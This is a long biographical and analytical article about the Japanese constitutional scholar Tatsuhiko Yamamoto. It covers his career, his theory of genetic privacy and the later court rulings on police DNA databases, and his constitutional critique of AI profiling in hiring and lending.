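# Tatsuhiko Yamamoto: career and work on privacy, AI and the Japanese constitution

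## Education, university posts and the constitutional background

Tatsuhiko Yamamoto (山本龍彦, born 1976) is a Japanese constitutional scholar and a professor at Keio University Law School in Tokyo. His main subject is privacy. He began with genetic testing, moved on to software that predicts people's behaviour, and has more recently written about online services that depend on holding people's attention. The Science Council of Japan's *Profile*, which the national academy prepared for a 2026 panel discussion, lists his major books as *The Dilemma of the Attention Economy*, *AI and the Constitution* and *The Paradox of "Hyper-Individualism"*. He has also chaired several government study groups on digital policy.

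He also writes a good deal on ordinary constitutional law. His entry in the national database of research grants, the National Institute of Informatics' *山本 龍彦*, lists a 2022 textbook on the structure of government with Miho Aoi, an edited volume on American judges, and papers on judicial review and popular sovereignty. The entry's researcher number, 90440370, helps distinguish him from Hajime Yamamoto, another constitutional scholar on Keio Law School's staff list, because searches for one readily turn up the other. Hajime Yamamoto trained at Waseda and Tokyo and has held guest professorships in Paris.

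### Degrees and first posts

Yamamoto took all his degrees at Keio University. According to *Professors*, the Keio University Law School staff list, he completed his undergraduate law degree in 1999, his master's in 2001 and his doctoral coursework in 2005, and received a Ph.D. in Law in 2007.

The two-year gap between the last two dates reflects a Japanese custom. Doctoral students can earn all the required credits, leave the graduate school without submitting a thesis, and receive the degree after submitting one later and having it examined by a panel. The Japanese term for leaving this way, 単位取得退学, means roughly "withdrawal after earning the credits" and does not imply failure. Two of the three professors who examined Yamamoto had done the same. Kiyoshi Yasutomi finished his coursework in 1979 and received his Keio doctorate in 1990, according to his professional profile, *kiyoshi yasutomi*.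 Go Koyama withdrew in 1990 after completing the requirements and also holds a Keio doctorate, according to Keio University's *Koyama, Gou*. Yamamoto's gap was short compared with that of Isao Kitai, a civil law professor on the same staff list, who took twenty-four years. Some of their colleagues list completed coursework but no doctorate.

English accounts of his career tend to misstate how his doctoral studies ended. The Science Council's translator wrote that he "completed the doctoral coursework without matriculation", which would mean that he never enrolled. The Japanese text on the same page has the standard phrase for withdrawing after earning the required credits.

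Yamamoto has one doctorate, but English translations of its name also vary. In Japanese it is 博士(法学), literally "doctor (law)". Keio Law School translates this as Ph.D. in Law, while FIN/SUM, a financial technology conference where he spoke in September 2019, listed it as an S.J.D., the abbreviation American law schools use for their own research doctorate. The staff list uses a third version, "Doctor of the Science of Law", for another Keio doctorate.

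The thesis, a 269-page constitutional study of genetic privacy, centred on dividing "genetic information" into kinds that the law should treat differently. Hideyuki Osawa chaired the panel, whose other members were Yasutomi and Koyama. All three were professors in Keio's Faculty of Law. Their report, Osawa, Yasutomi and Koyama (2007), *山本龍彦君学位請求論文審査報告*, is dated 21 June 2007 and unanimously recommends the degree. Yamamoto had published most of the chapters in the journal *Hōsei Ronkyū* as a doctoral student, and had written others by invitation after he started teaching at a university.

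The examiners thought he had entered a field that constitutional scholars had left almost untouched, perhaps because the science was hard to follow and kept changing. They also liked that he explained the background to foreign legal debates and then argued for what Japan should take from them. Comparative work in their discipline, they wrote, often only introduced another country's cases and theories.

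Professors are rarely hostile to a thesis from their own graduate school, so the panel's reservations deserve at least as much notice as its praise. One reservation concerned method. The thesis has a chapter on police DNA databases, which belong to criminal law as much as to constitutional law, and the panel doubted that one person could cover both fields properly. It urged Yamamoto to consider joint research with neighbouring fields, but admitted that constitutional scholars did not usually work that way.

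Keio Law School lists Yamamoto's earlier posts as assistant professor and then associate professor at the Faculty of Law of Toin University of Yokohama, but gives no years. Toin is the only earlier employer listed, so the examiners' remark about chapters written after he began teaching suggests that he was there by June 2007. FIN/SUM dates his Keio professorship from 2014. Neither profile gives the year he moved to Keio, and he may have arrived before 2014 at a lower rank. The Law School's entry lists no visiting position abroad, although many of his colleagues' entries do, and there is no good evidence that he held one.

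### Komamura, KGRI and the X Dignity Center

Keigo Komamura, a constitutional scholar in Keio's Faculty of Law, reached retirement at the end of March 2026, and his colleagues and former students filled an issue of the faculty's journal with dialogues and essays in his honour. The opening piece, Yamamoto's (2026) *献辞* ("Dedication"), is the fullest account of what Yamamoto owes to other people. In it, he describes himself as one of Komamura's juniors and picks out two debts from what he calls countless episodes.

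The first dates from Yamamoto's time as a doctoral student. Komamura joined Keio in April 2003 and soon afterwards started a reading group on the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, which read *Taking Rights Seriously* and *Law's Empire* in Japanese translation. Dworkin's best-known claim is that an individual's right can override a policy even when the policy would leave most people better off. Yamamoto recalls academic "tadpoles" arguing noisily with Komamura and struggling with the distance between constitutional law and legal philosophy. He credits the group with giving his research a new perspective, though he does not trace any specific doctrine to it. His account comes from a retirement tribute, where gratitude is expected, so it may overstate the group's influence.

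Yamamoto also owes Komamura a post at the Keio University Global Research Institute (KGRI). Komamura, then also an executive director of the university, set up the institute and became its first director. Keio University's *About KGRI* dates the founding to November 2016 and describes the institute as meant to bridge the university's faculties and graduate schools. It now has more than forty centres and projects, funded by outside money or internal grants. Yamamoto says Komamura brought him in as one of the deputy directors "some time" after the founding. He guesses that the reason was the little work he had done on human rights and advanced information technology, including AI.

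He gives no year for the appointment, but FIN/SUM was calling him a deputy director by September 2019. The Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto*, a 2023 speaker profile for the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy, gives the same title. He still held the post in August 2026, when Keio's list of KGRI officers named him as one of five deputy directors under the economist Teruo Nakatsuma. The Science Council's English profile puts the post among positions he "has held", but the Japanese version correctly uses the present tense. He is also still teaching. Keio University's *Details of a Researcher* lists courses for 2026 that include advanced public law and a Netflix-endowed lecture on "anime peace studies".

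His other current post is co-director of the X Dignity Center, a research centre inside KGRI. In August 2024, Yamamoto (2024) wrote in *The Intersection of Science, Technology, and Humanities in Universities* that the centre was established in June of that year. Keio University's *X Dignity Center* (2026) lists its official period of activity as starting on 1 July 2024, first as a "startup center" and then, from April 2026, as a centre with a term running to March 2029. In the dedication to Komamura, Yamamoto says it was founded "last year", which would mean 2025. The 2024 article is better evidence because it came out within weeks of the founding.

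The "X" stands for crossing between academic disciplines and between the university, industry and the public. Yamamoto is a co-director, along with Junichi Ushiba, a neuroscientist who works on rehabilitation, Takeharu Okubo, a historian of political thought, and Satoko Tokunaga, who studies medieval English literature. Komamura chaired the steering committee. There were five research units at the launch, and Yamamoto took the one on norms and institutions, whose job is to work out what laws a healthy information environment would need.

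The centre's purpose is not obvious from its name, because "dignity" can mean many things. Yamamoto argued in 2024 that modern law, the state and democracy all assume that people are at least partly rational and can choose for themselves. In his account, people have long suspected that free will is partly a fiction, but the legal system could still work on that basis. AI and neuroscience now make it possible to predict and steer choices directly, and he thinks this is making even the fiction hard to maintain. If so, scholars have to define afresh what it is about people that deserves protection, and lawyers cannot do that without scientists. The founders make a similar argument in the X Dignity Center's *X Dignity Declaration*, but they also refuse to assume that only humans have dignity and want to rethink the concept with other species and AI in view, which Yamamoto's article does not stress.

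This is a far more ambitious kind of joint research than his examiners had recommended in 2007. Yamamoto writes that when he was a graduate student, scientists sometimes shunned lawyers as the people who regulated them. Later they often invited him onto their projects, but they wanted "compliance support", meaning someone to check that the work did not break Japan's personal information law. They almost never asked him what the research was worth or which values it touched. He set up the centre partly to change how lawyers took part in such research.

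The X Dignity Center's *Members* lists as corporate supporters the advertising groups Dentsu and Hakuhodo DY, the telecoms company NTT, the *Yomiuri Shimbun* newspaper, an association for data analysis in personnel management, and LY Corporation, which runs the LINE messaging service and Yahoo! Japan. Several of these have a direct interest in advertising, profiling or platform rules, all of which Yamamoto criticises or wants the state to regulate. The list does not show that any supporter has influenced him, but he is working alongside the industries he writes about, which fits the centre's stated aim of drawing business into the discussion.

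In 2025 the constitutional scholar Yuhiko Miyake, surveying recent work for the journal *Kōhō Kenkyū*, wrote of a "Keio school" that applies constitutional law to rapid social and technical change. Yamamoto quotes the phrase warily in the dedication, saying it may be half a tease, and predicts that Komamura would frown at it. In the school's defence, he argues that Keio's constitutional scholars took up AI and brain technology because these subjects lead back to the questions modern constitutions began with, what an individual is and what counts as power, and not because the subjects were new.

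### Article 13 and the right to control one's own information

Most of Yamamoto's arguments start from Article 13 of the 1947 Japanese constitution. Its first sentence requires that all of the people be respected "as individuals". Its second makes their right to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness the supreme consideration in legislation and other governmental affairs, to the extent that it does not interfere with the public welfare.

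The word "privacy" does not appear in the constitution. Judges and scholars have derived a right to privacy from Article 13, which serves as a source of rights that the drafters did not list. In 1969, in a case about a police officer who photographed a student demonstration, the Supreme Court relied on the article to recognise a freedom not to have one's face and appearance photographed without consent or good reason. The court still found the photograph lawful because an offence was in progress, the police needed the evidence urgently, and their method was reasonable.

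From around 1970 scholars, above all Kōji Satō of Kyoto University, drew on American writing to build a broader theory of privacy. An older idea of privacy protected people against exposure, such as a newspaper printing intimate details for strangers to read. The newer theory, the right to control one's own information, gives people power over how others collect, use and disclose information about them. If an agency compiles an accurate file on someone and keeps it locked away, that person can object to the collection itself and ask to see the file and correct it, whereas the older idea makes it hard to identify an injury.

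Osawa, Yasutomi and Koyama described this right as already established in legal scholarship, usually based on the second sentence of Article 13. The Supreme Court, however, has protected particular interests in personal information without adopting the theory as such. When it upheld the national network of resident registers in 2008, it referred to a freedom not to have one's personal information disclosed to third parties or made public without good reason. Because that wording is about disclosure, it offers much less to someone who objects that an organisation has drawn conclusions from data it already holds. Yamamoto has returned to the theory several times, including in a 2019 article on the right itself and a 2020 piece with Masahiro Sogabe.

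How strongly a right is protected can also depend on which sentence of Article 13 it is based on. The second sentence limits rights by the public welfare, so a right based on it is open to being weighed against other interests. The first sentence, which says people shall be "respected as individuals", has no such limit, so a lawyer who can base an interest on it can argue for stronger protection. Yamamoto was already trying to do this in his thesis for one kind of genetic information.

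Article 13 refers to legislation and governmental affairs, so on its face it does not cover insurers, employers or social media companies. In the leading case, *Mitsubishi Jushi* (1973), a company refused to keep on a graduate at the end of his probation because he had concealed his part in student politics. He invoked the constitution's guarantees of equality and freedom of thought. The Supreme Court held that those guarantees govern relations between the state and individuals and do not apply directly between private parties. It added that where one private party's power over another exceeds what society can tolerate, the legislature can intervene, and judges can use the general clauses of the Civil Code, such as tort law and the rule that contracts against public policy are void.

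Under what Japanese lawyers call indirect application, a judge decides a case under private law and interprets its open-ended terms in light of constitutional values. A private body that mishandles personal data can be liable in tort even when the constitution does not apply to it directly. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that Waseda University, a private institution, had committed a tort against its students by giving the police a list of those attending a lecture by the Chinese president Jiang Zemin. The list contained little more than names, student numbers, addresses and telephone numbers, but the university could easily have asked the students first and had not done so.

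Another theory comes from Germany, and its best-known advocate in Japan is Koyama, one of Yamamoto's examiners. It holds that the state must not infringe a constitutional right itself and must also pass adequate laws to protect it when private conduct threatens it. Japan's 2003 personal information statute, which binds businesses, can be understood in this way. Critics worry that the theory gives the state a reason to intervene in private dealings in the name of freedom, and it does not specify how much protection is enough. When Yamamoto argues that a company's scoring system violates Article 13, his claim is therefore mostly about how judges should interpret private law and what the legislature should enact. His argument does not mean that the person scored could sue the company under the constitution alone.

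## Genetic privacy and the three kinds of genetic information

In his thesis, Yamamoto asked whether genetic information needs new law. When he began it, researchers were completing the Human Genome Project and lawyers had many worries. Insurers and employers might reject people over their genes, police forces were building DNA databases, and some people feared a return of eugenics or schools that used genetic tests to sort children by ability. According to the examiners' report, *山本龍彦君学位請求論文審査報告*, Yamamoto warned against hasty and excessive reactions. He wanted to separate the problems that existing law could handle, mainly through the right to control one's own information, from any that needed a new theory.

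He had published the core of his answer as a doctoral student. *Study on Genetic Privacy* (Yamamoto, 2002) divided "genetic information" into three types and examined the constitutional status of each. The thesis develops this division in three general chapters, then applies it in four more on relatives, employment, insurance and policing. Shogakusha published his book on the same subject, 『遺伝情報の法理論』 ("The Legal Theory of Genetic Information"), in 2008.

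### Annas, Gostin and genetic exceptionalism

Genetic exceptionalism is the view that genetic information differs so much from other medical information that it needs special legal protection. From the 1990s, American legislatures followed this view and passed statutes that covered only genetic information. Yamamoto studied the federal and state laws and found that they differed in how they defined and regulated genetic information. Some variation is normal among fifty states and a federal government, but he thought legislators were also using the term "genetic information" for several different things.

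Yamamoto read the scholarly debate over special protection for genetic information in the same way. George Annas, an American health lawyer who favoured special protection, compared a person's DNA to a coded diary of their future. Lawrence Gostin, another American health lawyer, objected that genetic data are hard to separate from the rest of a medical record, and that special rules are unfair to people whose illnesses have other causes. Yamamoto thought both men knew that genetic information was varied, but that Annas stressed the parts least like ordinary medical data and Gostin the parts most like it. A lawyer therefore has to say which genetic information is at issue before asking whether it is exceptional.

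Other Japanese lawyers were following this debate too. Setoyama (2005), in *Privacy of Genetic Information*, also set out genetic exceptionalism and reviewed it critically.

### One sample, three kinds of information

Yamamoto calls the genomic information inside a person, before any test has read it, the DNA information domain. For example, when a woman gives a hospital a cheek swab, the cells on it contain her whole genome, but nobody has read any of it. In his view, this information deserves almost absolute secrecy, so neither the state nor anyone else may force her to take a genetic test or secretly test her. The only limits he accepts come from the nature of the genome itself, such as her sharing much of it with her relatives.

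With her agreement, the hospital then tests for a variant that raises the risk of breast cancer, finds it, and records this in her file. The test result is DNA-acquired information. People who consider such results exceptional usually point out that they predict future illness, concern the patient's relatives and can carry a stigma. Yamamoto replied that diagnoses of cancer, tuberculosis or Hansen's disease can do the same. He therefore grouped test results with other sensitive data that the right to control one's own information already covers. In his view, doctors and officials should handle them with particular care, but lawyers need no new theory for them.

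Suppose the police obtain the same swab. Their laboratory examines a small number of sites in her non-coding DNA, which does not carry instructions for making proteins, and counts how often a short sequence repeats at each site. These counts are DNA-profile information. They can help show whether she left blood at a crime scene, but according to the science Yamamoto relied on, they revealed almost nothing about her health or character. He treated them like a fingerprint, as identifying information at the outer edge of privacy.

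Anyone who keeps a DNA swab after the hospital and the police have finished with it can still read the rest of the person's genome. A police force that stores samples therefore has much more than a set of DNA profiles. This is the basis for Yamamoto's strongest practical demand, that the police destroy samples.

### Respect for the individual or freedom of thought

Yamamoto did not think the ordinary right to control one's own information suited the DNA information domain. Sugimoto (2018) goes through the 2008 book's reasons for this and then disputes most of them in *遺伝情報の憲法的位置付けへの試論*, an article in a Kyushu University student law journal.

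Ordinary personal data come in fragments, and people can protest that a fragment misrepresents them. Yamamoto accepted that nobody is identical with their genome, but he thought it supplied the raw material from which a person develops, which makes it harder to reject a reading of it as false. DNA is also part of the body, so tampering with it comes close to tampering with the body. Whoever holds a genome can also keep extracting new information from it without the person knowing, such as a cancer risk one year and something about temperament the next.

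His other reasons concern control. People cannot sensibly manage information that neither they nor scientists yet understand. They also share it with parents, siblings and descendants, which gives them responsibilities as well as rights. Yamamoto worried that a full right of control would imply a right to clone oneself or to alter the genes one passes on. The right he proposed is therefore stronger than the usual one but narrower, since it keeps other people out but does not let holders do whatever they like with their own genome. Sugimoto answers the worry about cloning by arguing that a right to decide who sees information does not include a right to change the facts it describes, just as someone with a criminal record may control its disclosure but cannot erase the conviction.

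Because Yamamoto wanted almost absolute protection, he avoided the second sentence of Article 13, which has a public-welfare limit. He suggested as the basis either the first sentence, on respect for individuals, or Article 19, which guarantees freedom of thought and conscience. Japanese constitutional lawyers generally treat freedom of thought as absolute while a belief stays in someone's mind. Yamamoto argued that the genome is similar because a gene is invisible until it affects the body, much as a belief is invisible until someone expresses it. Both are also close to the centre of a person's identity, and some genes may affect the mind itself. He leaned towards Article 19 because scholars still disagreed about what the first sentence of Article 13 guarantees.

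This argument depends on genes mattering a great deal to who someone is, an awkward premise for a defender of human dignity. Yamamoto knew this, and he traced the history of genetic determinism, the belief that DNA largely fixes a person in advance. He noted that it had once been used in the persecution of Jews and that advocates of genetic privacy were now reviving it. He tried to distance himself from it by saying that the genome sets only background possibilities. Sugimoto thinks even this goes too far, because apart from a few single-gene disorders, most inherited traits depend on the environment, and people shape their own personalities within the limits they inherit.

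Part of Yamamoto's argument holds despite the objection, because an employer who believes that genes determine a person's future can harm a job applicant even if the belief is false. But false beliefs about any stigmatising medical fact can do the same harm, so this argument supports strong protection for the genome but doesn't show that the protection should be absolute.

Sugimoto also criticizes the comparison with thought, and this criticism is stronger. The state cannot extract everything in a person's mind, but people leave DNA on cigarette ends and drinking cups every day. Once a stranger has a sample, the information can no longer be kept secret, and the person needs a right to have the sample destroyed and the data deleted. The right to control one's own information already provides such remedies. Patients will also have to hand over their whole genomes more often as doctors tailor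 treatments to individuals, whereas nobody asks them to hand over their private beliefs.

### Relatives, employers and insurers

A genetic test can reveal information about relatives who never took it, and the patient may refuse to warn them. In *Safer v. Estate of Pack* (1996), a New Jersey appeals court held that a doctor's duty to warn could extend to a patient's family when the disease was hereditary. Iceland's Supreme Court has recognised a daughter's interest in controlling her dead father's genetic information. Yamamoto drew on American decisions and on the legal scholar Janet Dolgin, who feared that the individual would disappear into a "genetic family".

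Yamamoto argued that family ties strengthen the case for keeping the DNA information domain secret, presumably because reading one person's genome also exposes their relatives. But they can weaken a patient's claim to secrecy over DNA-acquired information. If a doctor already knows that a patient carries a dangerous variant, the interests of a sister who may carry it too can sometimes justify telling her. Yamamoto left the decision to context, so it is unclear how serious or treatable the disease must be.

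Yamamoto compared American employment law, which mostly focused on whether an employer had used genetic information to treat someone worse than other people, with European law, which focused on whether the employer should have collected the information at all. The thesis discusses *Norman-Bloodsaw* (1998), in which workers at a Californian research laboratory complained that it had secretly tested them for syphilis, pregnancy and the sickle cell trait. A federal appeals court let their discrimination claims proceed because the laboratory had allegedly singled out women and Black employees for some tests. Workers would find it hard to bring such a claim if their employer tested everyone in the same way, but they could still bring a privacy claim.

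Yamamoto preferred the European approach because genes are invisible. Employers usually notice an applicant's race or sex, so laws against racial and sex discrimination have to regulate how employers act on what they notice. With genes, the law can stop employers from obtaining the information in the first place. He called this position "gene-blind". It spares applicants from having to prove why an employer rejected them, which is also a problem, in a different form, in automated hiring. The two approaches have since moved closer together. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which the United States passed in 2008, restricts employers from both requesting genetic information and acting on it.

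Insurance is harder because insurers exist to price risk. They argue that it is fair to charge people according to their risk, and that without genetic information they face adverse selection: people who know they are likely to fall ill buy more cover at the average price, claims and then premiums rise, and healthier customers leave. Yamamoto thought "fairness" in insurance law was too vague to settle the matter. On adverse selection, he argued that insurers can object when applicants hide a bad test result, but have no good ground for demanding a new test, because applicants cannot hide what they do not know. He judged American statutes unsuitable and favoured the British model, which restricts insurers' use of testing to access the genome.

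The argument works well for people who have never taken a test but gives much less protection to those who have, and their number grows as testing gets cheaper. Sugimoto reported in 2018 that a machine could read a whole human genome for under a thousand dollars. If insurers may ask for existing results, some people will avoid tests that could help their doctors. Japan's legislature has not settled the question. Yonemura (2023), in *ゲノム情報利活用規制に関する現在の課題*, explained that the 2023 genome medicine act required the government to plan for genomic treatment but set no specific rules on genomic information.

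### Police databases

Yamamoto surveyed American police DNA databases and concluded that people should not overreact to them as long as they held only DNA-profile information. He took the same view of Japan's database, provided that the police met at least the standards that apply to photographing someone's face, such as an urgent need for evidence. Japan's database operates under 2005 rules from the National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, and Yamamoto thought its operation might not meet these standards.

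He was much more worried about stored samples. The state could use them to secretly search a person's whole genome, including any part connected with the mind. He wrote that this would "radically" change the relationship between state and citizen. He therefore wanted the police to destroy each sample as soon as they had extracted a profile.

Watanabe (2020), in *Police directive encouraged DNA collection for non-felonies*, an investigation for the news organisation Tansa, reported that the database had quadrupled since the National Police Agency ordered its expansion in 2012. It held data on about 1.2 million people, roughly one in a hundred people in Japan, according to Watanabe (2020), in *Police unresponsive to questions*. One of them was a man the police had caught fishing in a prohibited area.

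A case in Nagoya later tested the comparison with fingerprints. The plaintiff had led a campaign against an apartment block, and police arrested him after a scuffle with the site supervisor. A court acquitted him of assault, and he sued to have his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph deleted. *DNA型等抹消請求認容判決に小山意見書が与えた影響* (Tsukada, 2026), written by one of his lawyers, describes the rulings as the first in Japan to order such a deletion. Go Koyama, one of Yamamoto's examiners, argued in expert evidence that the police had taken the data to investigate one alleged assault, and that keeping them for future investigations after the acquittal served a new purpose that needed its own legal basis.

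In January 2022 the district court held that a DNA profile deserves at least as much protection as a fingerprint, which is close to Yamamoto's position. The High Court went further in August 2024. Arai (2025), in *公権力が有する無罪確定者のDNA型等のデータ抹消をめぐる事件の控訴審判決*, quotes it as holding that fingerprints and DNA profiles need at least as much protection as a person's beliefs, medical history or criminal record, partly because courts tend to treat a match as near-conclusive proof. The judges therefore kept the two together but ranked both well above where Yamamoto had. They also identified dangers particular to DNA, noting that a profile can reveal family relationships, including secrets about someone's birth, and that people shed DNA wherever they go, so a discarded mask could end up at a crime scene.

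The High Court called the police rules an inadequate substitute for a statute, though better than nothing, and urged parliament to legislate. The state did not appeal, so the Supreme Court has not ruled on the point. The courts ordered the deletion of data, but Yamamoto was mainly concerned about the samples. Tsukada notes that South Korea and Taiwan already require the authorities to destroy a suspect's sample straight after analysis. German law also requires the authorities to destroy the genetic material.

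### Criticisms of the classification

Osawa, Yasutomi and Koyama found the thesis persuasive on police databases if one accepts the threefold division, but they were less sure about the division itself and wanted a clearer basis for it, since the science was moving quickly. They also thought that anyone proposing almost absolute protection for the DNA information domain has to spell out what it involves, and they left this to Yamamoto's later research.

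The panel also called for joint research with criminal lawyers. Yasutomi had reason to press this point, since he had published an article on police DNA databases, Yasutomi (2005), *犯罪捜査とDNA型情報データベース*, two years earlier. The Nagoya case only partly supports the panel's advice. The plaintiff's lawyers turned to an academic for help, but Koyama is a constitutional scholar, and according to Tsukada, it was Koyama's opinion that compared German criminal procedure with Japan's police rules.

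Sugimoto later questioned the biology behind Yamamoto's scheme. In the 2002 article, Yamamoto had defined the DNA information domain as the part of DNA that codes for proteins, which is about 2 per cent of the total. This was narrower than the examiners' later description. His comparison with fingerprints assumed that non-coding DNA reveals hardly anything except identity, but Sugimoto cites research in which about 95 per cent of the single-letter DNA variations linked to disease lay in non-coding DNA. Police profiles may also allow an estimate of someone's ethnic origin. If the dividing line is unreliable, he argues, the law should protect the whole genome. He proposes a new division into physical samples, the sequence data that machines read from them, and the meaning that experts draw from the data. The law would protect samples almost as part of the body. Sequence data and their interpretation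 would count as ordinary sensitive information, which the state could use only for very strong reasons. He admits that this gives officials less clear limits than Yamamoto's scheme.

The 95 per cent figure is a stronger objection to the narrow definition of the domain than to the category of police profiles. It shows that non-coding DNA is not necessarily harmless, but the few sites that police laboratories use could still reveal little about health.

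Yamamoto conceded in the 2008 book that his classification was not fixed, as Sugimoto acknowledges, but he does not appear to have answered the article in print. He could keep the three kinds by defining DNA-profile information by what the chosen sites reveal, wherever they are in the genome. Police profiles would then no longer be classed with fingerprints if scientists learned to read more from them, and the family relationships that worried the Nagoya judges are already a reason to reconsider that grouping.

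## AI profiling and respect for the individual

In his work on genetics, Yamamoto worried that anyone holding a person's genome could keep learning new things from it without the person knowing. In 2017 he moved from genes to databases with two books. Shinzansha published 『プライバシーの権利を考える』 ("Thoughts on Privacy Rights") in September, and Asahi Shimbun Publications published 『おそろしいビッグデータ』 ("Scary Big Data") in November. According to the National Diet Library's catalogue, the first rebuilds privacy as a legal concept for an information society, and the second is about the risks of profiling.

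Yamamoto then edited a larger book, *AIと憲法* ("AI and the Constitution"), a 473-page collection that Nikkei's book publisher released in August 2018 (Yamamoto, 2018). He wrote the introduction and the first chapter, and Kudo, Kurita and colleagues (2018) contributed chapters on subjects such as schools, elections and criminal trials.

Yamamoto has said little about this change of subject. Judging from the books, it seems to have been a small one, because a genetic test and a prediction from shopping data can both reveal something that a person has never disclosed. The 2018 volume also mentions genes as an example of data that employers should not use, even though it might make predictions more accurate. This is an interpretation of the texts, and his reasons may have been different.

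By profiling, Yamamoto means the automated prediction of a person's traits, ability or behaviour from data about them. The big data book gives an example, which Jun Saijō (2025) quotes in a reading guide for engineering students at Kindai University. Suppose a computer finds that women of a certain age who buy unscented lotion, particular supplements and a large bag at about the same time are often pregnant. A shop can then apply the pattern to one customer and guess that she is pregnant, even if she has told no one. Yamamoto called big data both frightening and wonderful, and argued for using such analysis with restraint rather than banning it.

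### The rejected applicant

Yamamoto traced the consequences of AI profiling for one person in a presentation to a panel he belonged to at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry's record dates the presentation to 9 November 2017, at the second joint meeting of two subcommittees of its Conference toward AI Network Society. The record also mentions a Yamamoto on the main conference, but this is a different person.

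Yamamoto's (2017) slides, *憲法調和的なAI社会は可能か？* ("Is an AI society in harmony with the constitution possible?"), open with a story. A telecoms company, Y, uses AI to predict how suitable graduates are for its jobs, and keeps secret what information the system uses and how much weight each item has. X, a final-year student, submits an application form and is rejected. X then learns that the system also uses material outside the form, such as social media, and wonders whether the reason was an online friendship with a civic activist, or a "like" given years earlier to a photograph of a foreign dissident.

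X takes a job in a fast-food restaurant and applies again the next year. Y rejects X again, and so do companies B and C, which use the same system. X asks Y how the AI reached its decision, but Y refuses to say, citing trade secrets. X still does not know what to improve and moves between low-paid jobs with employers that do not use AI profiling.

At thirty, after studying business alone, X applies online for a bank loan to start a company. The bank also uses a profiling system and refuses without giving reasons, so X cannot tell whether the years of low-paid work were to blame. Other organisations with such systems keep turning X away. X begins to feel inferior and discovers many people in the same position, which Yamamoto calls a "virtual slum". They might have supported one another, but X has heard that contact with them on social media lowers a person's score. Finally, a health-monitoring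 service notifies X on X's phone that X seems depressed, and X loses the will to live.

Yamamoto was describing a possible future, one that would require employers to rely on the same system, or on systems that make the same mistakes, and nobody to look at the application again. But the shared system also makes the scenario persuasive. An applicant whom a human recruiter unreasonably dislikes can try another company, where a different recruiter may disagree. If every company uses the same software, the applicant has no such second chance, even if the software is more accurate than the average recruiter.

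Part of this hypothetical soon had a real counterpart. In 2019 it emerged that the company behind Rikunabi, a large Japanese job site for students, had been selling employers predictions of which students would turn down a job offer. It had not obtained valid consent from some of the students, and Japan's privacy regulator formally told it to improve its practices. The company said employers had agreed not to use the predictions to reject applicants, so the case is closer to X's first discovery than to the virtual slum.

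### Which interests the system harms

Yamamoto listed the constitutional interests after telling the story and did not link each one to a particular moment, but most of them match a recognisable step in it. His fullest explanation is in the first chapter of "AI and the Constitution". Akemi Yokota (2019), an administrative lawyer then at Chiba University, summarises it in her review, *効率性や経済合理性を「ほどほどに」統御するための公法学*.

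The first rejection already raises a problem under Article 13. Yamamoto divides respect for the individual into four layers, from human dignity to diversity, and treats the middle two as the core. These require that people count equally as persons, not merely as members of a group, and that they be free to design their own lives. A profiling system estimates how people who share X's recorded attributes usually turn out, without examining X as an individual in this sense. In the slides, Yamamoto compared this to putting individuals on a conveyor belt and suggested that respecting them properly takes time and money.

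Human recruiters also generalise, for instance from an applicant's university. Yamamoto answers that recruiters work from limited information, so a rejected applicant can often guess the reason, whereas an AI system may draw on almost anything. This is a good argument against secrecy but a less convincing one against judging people by group patterns, because a recruiter who openly rejects everyone from a certain university is doing that too.

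The refusal to explain harms X's freedom to design a life. Without reasons, X cannot correct a mistake or sensibly change course, a situation Yamamoto compares to Kafka. He also thinks people lose the ability to perform, presumably meaning that applicants can prepare how they present themselves at an interview but cannot control the profile that software has built from years of data.

When X later approaches the bank, the harm comes from information about X's past. Yamamoto relies on a 1994 Supreme Court judgment about a non-fiction book, *Gyakuten* ("Reversal"), whose author had named a man convicted many years earlier. The man had served his sentence and built a new life, and the court recognised his interest in not having his rehabilitation disturbed. Yamamoto derives from this a broader freedom to start again. He wants the law to let people remove what he calls "data stigma" through a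 right to have old information deleted under certain conditions.

He also uses a 2013 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule giving children born outside marriage half the inheritance of their siblings. The court reasoned that the law must not disadvantage children for something they could neither choose nor correct. Family background or genes might improve a prediction, but Yamamoto argues that fairness under the constitution rules out some accurate predictors, whereas an actuary may call it fair to use every fact that predicts risk. His thesis had taken a similar "gene-blind" position on hiring.

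Article 14, which guarantees equality, applies if the system learned from biased decisions or from data that included few people like X. Yamamoto cites *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a Wisconsin defendant challenged a judge's use of a commercial risk score whose maker kept its workings secret. The state's Supreme Court allowed such scores but required warnings about their limits. Yamamoto also asks whether software could create a new kind of discrimination, against a supposedly "inferior" segment of people who belong to no traditional minority.

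### More data and the problem of consent

Companies can try to correct wrong predictions about people like X by collecting more data. Yamamoto calls this the "more data" principle, and he calls its conflict with privacy the "privacy dilemma". When people withhold their data, predictions about them become less accurate, and the gaps can distort predictions about others. Yokota repeats Yamamoto's example of a survey that used smartphone location data to find roads needing repair. Residents of richer districts supplied more of the data, so the survey risked overlooking damage in poorer ones.

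His answer depends on the stage at which a company uses the data. He describes a cycle in which companies collect data, look for patterns, apply a pattern to a particular person, act on the prediction and later check whether it was right. In the first stage, the company is not interested in any particular person, so it can pool non-identifying data without directly infringing people's right to control their own information, although the risk of identification grows as it adds attributes. In the third stage, it applies a pattern to an individual and may infer something that the person would have refused to disclose.

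Japan's personal information law requires consent before a business acquires sensitive information, such as medical history or beliefs. Yamamoto argues that an accurate prediction of a sensitive fact should count as acquiring it. Otherwise a company could avoid asking about an illness by calculating the answer from other data. He borrows his test from the 1964 *After the Banquet* case, in which a politician sued over a novel by Yukio Mishima. The Tokyo District Court held that privacy could cover material that readers might take for facts about someone's private life, even if it was partly fictional. Yamamoto would likewise require consent where people are likely to take a computer's prediction for fact.

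This also explains why he treats a computer's output differently from a recruiter's hunch, which requires no consent. But his proposal covers only accurate predictions, and X could lose a job just as easily over a false prediction of illness if the employer believed it. The reasoning in the 1964 case seems to cover false predictions too. The regulator's guidelines take a much narrower view than Yamamoto. Under them, data such as a record of buying religious books are not sensitive information merely because someone could infer a sensitive fact from them.

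Some Japanese scholars doubt that the law can rely so heavily on consent when connected devices and AI constantly use personal data. They would replace the right to control one's information with a right to have others handle it properly. That right might help X more than another consent form, since a student who needs a job can hardly refuse to sign.

### Constitutional principles in the market

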